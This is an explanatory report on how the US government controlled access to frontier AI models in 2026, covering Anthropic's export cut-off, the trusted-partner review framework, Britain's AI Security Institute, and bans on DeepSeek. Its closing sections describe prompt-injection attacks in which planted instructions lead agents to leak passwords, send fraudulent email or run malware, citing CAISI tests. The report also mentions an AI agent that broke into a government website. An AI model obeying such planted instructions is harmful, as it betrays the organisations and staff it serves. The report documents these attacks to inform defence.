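Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process for sharing models with the government. That process is officially voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse after seeing Anthropic lose two products in an evening.

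### Whether cut-offs push customers to Chinese models

Customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight through no fault of their own. One customer, Legion, told the court that each day without the model disrupted its product and left its engineers idle, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

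Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learn from such cut-offs not to rely on American AI. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which a customer can keep running whatever the US government decides. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The day after the order, Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promoted it as available across borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

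These announcements show that competitors saw a marketing opportunity, but not that customers switched. Zhipu may have timed its release to take advantage of the order, but it could hardly have built the model overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The order was less than three weeks old when they wrote, so it cannot explain much of that rise. OpenRouter's customers may also not be typical, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models.

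The argument is more convincing for organisations that choose a supplier for years at a time. A foreign hospital or bank may decide that a slightly weaker model on its own computers is safer than a better one it could suddenly lose access to. The order lasted only 18 days, but the department has kept the right to impose another.

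## The White House's trusted partners for unreleased models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to let the government test their most capable models early and help choose the first outside organisations to use them, which the order calls "trusted partners". The administration has not published how it selects these partners. Participation is voluntary, but ten days after the signing the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the administration's critics doubt that a developer can now safely refuse to take part.

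### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Several departments design the test and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, then consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to learn how its own model scored.

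Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. Under the order, the partners' early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. These purposes are the closest thing to a selection criterion in the public text.

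The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves.

Besides large technology companies, the order is meant to benefit rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Another section directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help them get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But by its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a water company left off the list could not rely on it to sue.

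Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 3 therefore gives officials no licensing power, but the order leaves intact whatever powers agencies have under other laws. This is narrower than Axios's description of the order as barring such requirements, which summarised a White House official's argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on export law, so it did not contradict the clause, whatever its other legal weaknesses.

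### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

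The source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. But OpenAI believed that Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. Officials could not use the classified threshold to settle the question, because they had until August to set it.

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI did not name them. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported that all were based in the United States, but that their employees overseas could also use the model. Access therefore depended on a person's employer, as it did under Lutnick's letter on Mythos 5 from the same day.

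The accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. In its announcement, OpenAI described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it had merely told officials who they were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to the company, the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo obtained by The Information and cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). He also wrote publicly that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reported. Altman had taken part in the talks, so his words are good evidence that officials could at least reject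 a customer, though it is less clear whether they also proposed any.

The restriction lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

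Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, but did not describe them. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) quotes him as supporting government testing as long as the process is "understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 review was reasonably quick, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair because neither side has explained what OpenAI changed or why those 20 companies qualified.

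### Whether officials took over the companies' own lists

A week after the public release, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the latest frontier models. The article relied on two unnamed people. One said that a new government programme, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. Partners in rollouts like those Anthropic and OpenAI had been running through Project Glasswing and Daybreak would also need explicit government approval. Constantin's article for The Next Web relays CNBC's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

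Gold Eagle appears to be the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the president told officials to form in his executive order. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws, checks the findings and helps distribute patches, but has no stated role in deciding who may use a model. If CNBC's source was right, the White House had added a power over access.

Later events support only part of the report. The government now helps review applications to Anthropic's top tier for cyber defenders, which the Glasswing members are joining. But Anthropic's published procedure describes no such review for its two lower tiers, and OpenAI's public conditions for Daybreak do not include government approval. Officials may still exert influence privately, particularly over the companies' unreleased models.

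### The framework that the White House did not publish

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was complete. White House staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Three people told Axios that the administration did not plan to release it to anyone outside the process (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The executive order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, so keeping the framework private was the administration's choice.

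Another Axios article, *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. A group of officials, rather than a single office, would be responsible for the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because later training can change what a model can do.

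These precautions would protect an unreleased model while the government has it. An outsider cannot tell from them what happens once a partner receives access, and the people who described the framework mentioned no security standard for partners.

The framework reportedly describes a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Under the order, coverage depends on hacking ability alone. A model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might fit the framework's definition and still fall below the NSA's threshold. If the description is accurate, a developer could not tell in advance whether officials would ask to see its model.

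The framework leaves out open models. A list of approved recipients would do little good once such a model is public, and the framework relies on cooperation that Chinese laboratories are unlikely to offer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A US developer can also avoid the framework by publishing its model's weights, even though a review before release would be the government's only chance to catch a serious problem.

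The review framework's secrecy favours companies that have already seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small laboratory that hopes to build a frontier model cannot plan for rules it has not read, while the largest companies can ask officials what the rules mean.

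| | Published | Reported, mostly from unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified cyber threshold, as the NSA director decides | Closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks | The threshold; how officials interpret the definition |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | Secure storage, access logs, limits on employees | What starts the clock; whether officials can extend it |
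| How partners qualify | Developers and officials select them together | Officials approved GPT-5.6 customers individually | Criteria, application route and who has the final say |
| Who the partners are | No list | Around 20 US companies had GPT-5.6 early | Names; whether foreign governments qualify |

### How to become a trusted partner

By September companies badly wanted to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion about the programme. Early access lets a bank look for flaws in its systems before criminals get a model of similar ability, and lets a software company start building products before its competitors.

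The six-person security contractor in Ohio from the earlier example can read Anthropic's conditions and prepare an application. But it would not know which office to write to about the White House's list, whether a firm of its size could qualify, or whether a developer had to nominate it.

CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Altman, who called the process "productive", said so. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had by then asked the White House in writing to release the framework.

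A month later, on 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that trusted-partner status still had no public criteria, which makes it impossible to assess properly whether an organisation is eligible. Four days after that, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that nobody outside the process knew which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The administration does not appear to have published any selection criteria by early December.

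### Who tests the models

The testers' findings can determine whether a model goes to the public or only to chosen partners. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wider release. But the executive order does not mention CAISI and gives the decision on covered models to the NSA's director. It is not publicly known how officials combine the two agencies' findings or what happens if the agencies disagree.

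CAISI has also become less independent, if recent reports are right. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported, citing two former government officials, that officials at the centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

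Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worried that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. The risk for partner selection is that the White House could influence both the test that justifies a restriction and the list of organisations exempt from it. Without published test results, a company left off the list could not tell whether the model was really too dangerous for it to receive.

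The administration has since turned to how companies supervise themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed on 29 September. On 3 December, members of the president's AI task force met the signatories to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committees to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The reported commitments do not cover the choice of partners, so an auditor might confirm that a company monitors its models properly without asking why one hospital received early access and another did not.

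### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration has built the "functional equivalent" of a licensing regime, though it accepts that no single step did this. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request, so that developers cooperate because they fear what would happen if they refused. Adam Conner wrote both this paper and the Lawfare article, so they should count as one critic's view.

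The White House says that testing is voluntary and that decisions on the "timing and scope" of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Legally, the first claim is largely right. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without a statute, and the executive order does not invoke one. No known law required OpenAI to get approval for GPT-5.6.

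The second part is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said at the time. Altman called the preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning to launch to everyone. OpenAI made the final decision, but it described the restricted launch as the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a refusal to cause more delay. It also said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

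The evidence for the implied threat is circumstantial. OpenAI received the government's request less than two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw two models, and its executives almost certainly noticed the connection. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before the order to Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain why OpenAI first cooperated. That fear may explain why it accepted approval of individual customers, a condition it had not anticipated.

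"Licensing" exactly describes the June letter to Anthropic. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI received a request and faced no known penalty. Still, a request from officials who have just shown they can stop a release is much stronger than an ordinary invitation. No developer is publicly known to have refused and launched anyway, which would be the best test. But companies need not disclose whether they take part, so a refusal might never become public.

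Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

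Some of the president's allies have also objected. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He argued that restrictions could make the United States lose its lead. Published criteria would not satisfy him if they still kept a model from most customers for weeks. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, objected instead to the lack of preparation and expertise behind what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported.

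### Proposals for published rules

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She asks for a process that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could understand. The government would publish which abilities trigger a review and the criteria for early access. It would also set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials cited a legal power to stop it. A developer that disagreed would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

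The strongest reason for secrecy is that if the NSA published its benchmark questions, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry US officials most. De Mooy replies that export law has long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could similarly set a public threshold for the computing power used to train a model. She admits that this would be only a rough screen, since a developer can greatly improve a model after its main training with relatively little extra computing.

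The need to protect the NSA's tests does not justify secrecy about how partners qualify. Publishing a requirement that partners run critical infrastructure, protect their accounts properly and report leaks would reveal nothing about those tests. Officials could publish the criteria but withhold the names of any partners that attackers might target to reach an unreleased model.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on an organisation's function. It also wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's work, because the agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities. But the centres the Federation names hold contracts with the Pentagon, which includes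 the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

The administration could publish criteria and deadlines on its own, but it could also withdraw them at any time. Congress would probably have to pass a law to give an excluded organisation or a delayed developer rights that a court would enforce. Such a law might well create an open licensing system, with an application, a deadline and an appeal, which the White House says it does not want.

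## Britain's AI Security Institute and access for allied governments

The White House's influence over who sees new models early also affects allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but most of these models come from American companies. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. British ministers announced in October that they had kept the institute's access, but the only model they named came from Google.

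### What the institute receives

AISI has roughly 100 employees, who come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When they find a weakness in a model, they tell the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. By May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

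The institute studies whether models could help with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons or other crimes, and whether they could become dangerous by acting on their own. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps by itself.

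A tester can run such a simulation without holding the model's weights, by sending requests to the developer's servers. Testing safeguards properly can require more access, because if a filter blocks a request for an exploit, an ordinary user cannot see whether the model itself would have refused. The tester may want a version with the filter switched off, or an explanation of how the filter works, and either would be valuable to an attacker. AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, but ministers have described its access only in general terms and have not said how much developers reveal about their safeguards.

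The institute gets models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its US counterpart began similarly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the American agreements as memorandums that do not legally bind either side. In May 2026 the US centre announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

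British ministers have shown little interest in making access compulsory. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The government's October 2026 measures did not change this. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Developers therefore have no duty to share their models with the institute.

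### How the dispute developed

Until September the voluntary system had worked well for Britain. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a minister claimed that very few bodies besides the institute had been able to examine Mythos and Fable in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June had cut off foreign users from both models, so even a tester that had helped prepare them for release could no longer count on using them.

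Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar US organisations had received the model. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers.

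OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office pointed to this test when reporters asked about Mythos 5.1. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the matter in the House of Commons on 9 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes a reply in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke generally about AI's risks and benefits for national security.

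AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller answer that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear on release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute talked to Anthropic every day and still had long-standing arrangements with the major developers. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The two accounts are compatible because de Zoete wrote about who was excluded but gave no reason for the exclusion.

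Parliament also had difficulty getting information from the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had been asking for a meeting since July. AISI had just offered a date that fell during a parliamentary recess. MPs had no easy way to find out how secure the institute's access was.

Politico then reported that the White House's request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received them. Mint relayed the official's explanation that the developers were American and that the White House had treated every earlier frontier model the same way. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that Politico's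 report relied on two anonymous sources, but the report is fairly credible because one of them was the official defending the policy.

Mint infers that Anthropic was following the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1. The timing fits, but a request to let American agencies go first would explain only a delay. US organisations already had the model on 1 September, and AISI still did not receive it. OpenAI's conduct fits the request better, since the company put Astra through the White House's voluntary review and also let AISI test it before release.

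After the June order ended, Anthropic did not immediately restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 because it was still discussing that access with the government. It may then have limited the next version to US organisations partly out of caution, to avoid the question of foreign access. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly confirmed this.

### What changed in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give Britain early access without defying the White House. Reuters asked the president's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, but none replied immediately (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

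Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed part of the story the next day in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He said Britain had worked with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks had taken place at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", a Google model.

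The word "retain" is careful, since ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything more than Mythos 5.1. The statement also does not mention a US request or its withdrawal. The claim of a reversal therefore depends mainly on press reports.

The test of Gemini 4 Argon is also only weak evidence that the dispute is over. The reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google's cooperation does not show that either company has resumed sharing. Google had already announced that it would limit the model to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. AISI could evidently obtain a restricted model, but it is unclear whether AISI received Argon before Google's first outside users did.

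When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Even if he is right about the White House, withdrawing a request only leaves developers free to share their models, and they can still refuse to do so.

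By the end of November Burnham was appealing to the companies directly. He spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 28 November, and two days later told a parliamentary committee that AI could be approaching the point where it improves itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It is unclear from the release whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1 or a later Mythos model.

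### Access for the European Union and other allies

Unlike Britain, the European Union can legally demand access to a model in some circumstances under its AI Act, but Farrell argues that the European Commission's AI Office needs something closer to AISI's ability to recruit experts. Britain can pay technical specialists double a normal civil-service salary and has sped up their hiring. The AI Office employs its technology specialists on contracts renewed each year for at most six years. Its post of lead scientific adviser, advertised in late 2024, was still empty in April.

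Farrell wants each side to adopt the other's strengths, so that decisions such as who may use Mythos come under public oversight. This combination would have worked better for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, so it could argue that it had never placed Mythos 5.1 on that market. De Zoete's letter implies that no EU body had access to Mythos 5.1 on release either, whatever its legal powers.

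A European demand could also conflict with an American order. If the Commerce Department again required a licence to share a model with foreigners, Anthropic might have to break either US export law or the AI Act. It would probably obey the US government, which can bring criminal charges against it and controls its home market. A legal right to inspect a model is therefore useful mainly when the US government does not object.

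Allies can also receive advanced models for defence through Project Glasswing, but its foreign members look for flaws in their own software, while testers look for the worst the model can do. Membership therefore does not give a government an early, independent view of an unreleased model.

Countries without their own institute may get some of that insight from Britain. Burnham has promised to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and plans to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He has not said whether a third country could see the results of tests on unreleased American models. If it could, the White House would need to consider the security of every government that Britain helps.

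### How to vet a foreign agency

A developer or the US government could judge a foreign testing agency on at least four points. The public statements about the September dispute do not make any of them a condition of access.

| Criterion | Risk it would reduce | What is public about AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | An employee leaks an exploit or the workings of a safeguard | Some staff come from intelligence agencies; ministers' statements give no required clearance |
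| Secure premises and networks | An intruder steals test results or login details | Ministers' statements do not describe them |
| Limits on onward sharing | Findings reach other agencies, countries or rival developers | The institute publishes some results; its limits are unclear |
| Reciprocity | One country supplies access and gets nothing back | Britain and the US agreed in 2024 to develop tests together |

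The US official who defended the request cited the developers' nationality as the reason and did not accuse AISI of poor security. AISI could not have met that objection by improving its physical security or background checks.

Secure premises would matter most if a developer handed over a model's weights. When AISI tests a model on the developer's servers, the main dangers are stolen login details and leaked findings.

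Limits on onward sharing are harder to write, because a testing agency is useful only if it can share some of its findings. In 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and gave the results to its American counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. In an April 2026 open letter, summarised by the law firm Wiggin, ministers warned business leaders that the British institute had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. That finding helps defenders and is of little use to attackers, but a working exploit from the same tests would be dangerous for almost anyone to have. A sensible rule would let the institute publish scores but send exploits only to the model's developer and the maker of the faulty software.

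The rule should also cover other parts of the agency's own government. An intelligence service may want to keep an unpatched flaw for spying, and some of AISI's staff used to work for one. There is no public sign that the institute has passed a flaw to an intelligence service, but a written ban would reassure the White House more than a general promise would.

Developers also worry that their information could reach competitors, since AISI's staff see unreleased models from several companies. A similar concern arose in September over Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, who took a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. The committee chair, Chi Onwurah, asked in a letter to Narayan what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).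 Rules on where AISI's testers may work next would address the same risk.

Britain has no major AI developer of its own whose models it could offer the United States in exchange, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Britain can offer test results from AISI, which is much better funded than the US centre. These results are most valuable to American officials if AISI receives a model early enough for its findings to affect the release.

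### Whether American systems should come first

The case for letting the US test a model first is strongest when the model can find new flaws in widely used software. If a tester abroad learns of a flaw in an American utility's control system before the utility has a patch, one more organisation holds information that could leak. American agencies could use a few weeks of exclusive access to find the worst flaws and have them fixed. The delay would do Britain little harm if the developer also waited for AISI to test the model before releasing it.

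The developer may not wait, however. If AISI had to wait until the White House's review ended, which can take up to 30 days, it would receive the model no earlier than the first American companies. It might then need days or weeks to finish its tests, and outsiders would already be using the model when it found any serious problem.

Going first also protects Americans less than it seems to, because the United States and Britain run much of the same software. Attackers can use a patch made for an American company to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Allied governments need to know about the most urgent patches at the same time as American users. A model can also harm these governments directly, as happened when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and accessed private data.

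British pilot projects using frontier models found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 government departments, according to Narayan's statement. The statement does not say that the projects depended on unreleased models, so the result is stronger evidence for giving allies capable models for defence than for giving AISI every model before release.

The argument about independent testing is more directly relevant to AISI. In June Gizmodo reported doubts about whether the US centre could keep sharing its findings publicly, and the centre later stopped publishing its research. If only American agencies test a model, allied governments may have to take the word of the developer or the White House. Private testers fill part of the gap. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, used Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode to test Gemini 3. But these firms work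 with the developer, so a foreign government cannot rely on them to warn it.

AISI also depends on the companies it examines for access, and might soften its criticism to keep it. Its record of finding major gaps in every leading model suggests that it had not done so by May. The pressure may have increased since then, because a developer has left the institute out. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes a delicate balance between staying in touch with the powers that develop advanced AI and answering louder calls for regulation at home.

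On balance, the US argument justifies giving American agencies a short head start, particularly while they deal with specific unpatched flaws, but not withholding a model from a trusted foreign tester once dozens of private American organisations are using it. The model's outputs could also leak from any of those organisations, and AISI, unlike most of them, exists to find what the developer has missed.

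## Governments that bar AI vendors from their own systems, with DeepSeek and Anthropic as examples

Governments are also customers of AI companies. Like any institution that sends its data to an outside model, they have to vet the vendor, and they sometimes bar one. Several governments have restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek since early 2025, mainly because of where its users' data goes. In March 2026 the Pentagon barred the American developer Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose.

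### DeepSeek's hosted service and its downloadable models

People who use DeepSeek's app, website or API send their prompts to the company, which states in its privacy policy that it stores personal data on servers in China. Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. Officials in Beijing could therefore demand a foreign ministry's prompts, and the ministry would probably never find out. This concern is based mainly on what the law allows rather than on a known case.

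DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a ministry can run them on its own computers without sending the company anything. If a cloud company runs them for the ministry, that company receives the prompts, and the ministry has to vet it instead of DeepSeek.

Running a model locally does not change how it behaves, so hidden instructions in an email could still misdirect it, as in the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. If a tax office let a local DeepSeek model answer its email, a fraudster might get the model to send him staff passwords through the office's own mail server, even though no data had gone to China. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, where an agent is a model that can take actions such as sending email.

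| Risk | DeepSeek's hosted service | Weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach servers in China | Yes | No, unless other software sends them |
| DeepSeek changes or withdraws the model | Yes | No, the user keeps the copy |
| Outsiders hijack the model | Yes | Yes |
| The model complies with harmful requests | Yes | Yes, and users can remove its safeguards |
| Answers favour the Chinese government's views | Yes | Yes, though further training may reduce this |

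### The main restrictions on DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. It had asked them what personal data they collected and where they kept it, and they had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order protects the public and is not a rule about government computers. It has little effect on someone who runs the model's weights at home, because DeepSeek receives no data from that person.

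On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed government bodies to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices and to prevent staff from reinstalling them. Private citizens could still use the app. The word "products" seems broad enough to cover downloaded weights, although the risk of sending data abroad comes mostly from the app and the website.

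In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the country's privacy regulator investigated. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The text of users' prompts went to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts that month, and downloads resumed. A customer who had vetted only DeepSeek would have missed another company that held its prompts, though the finding does not show that the Chinese government read any of the data.

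In early 2025, US government bodies such as the Navy and NASA told their staff to avoid DeepSeek. Congress then passed the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek off its systems. Because the ban depends on who developed the model, not where it runs, it appears to cover local copies as well.

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend the idea to the whole executive branch. Officials would keep a list of AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, and agencies could use the listed products only for limited purposes such as research. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law, and no other government-wide rule against DeepSeek appears to exist. A Justice Department rule on sending Americans' data to China applies to companies and individuals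 and does not govern which AI an agency may use.

### What US government testers found in DeepSeek's models

In September 2025, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, published the most detailed official comparison of DeepSeek with American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

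To test for hijacking, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions for them to find. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow the instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A tax office would want to know the absolute rates before deciding how much the model could do without supervision, since a 12-fold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

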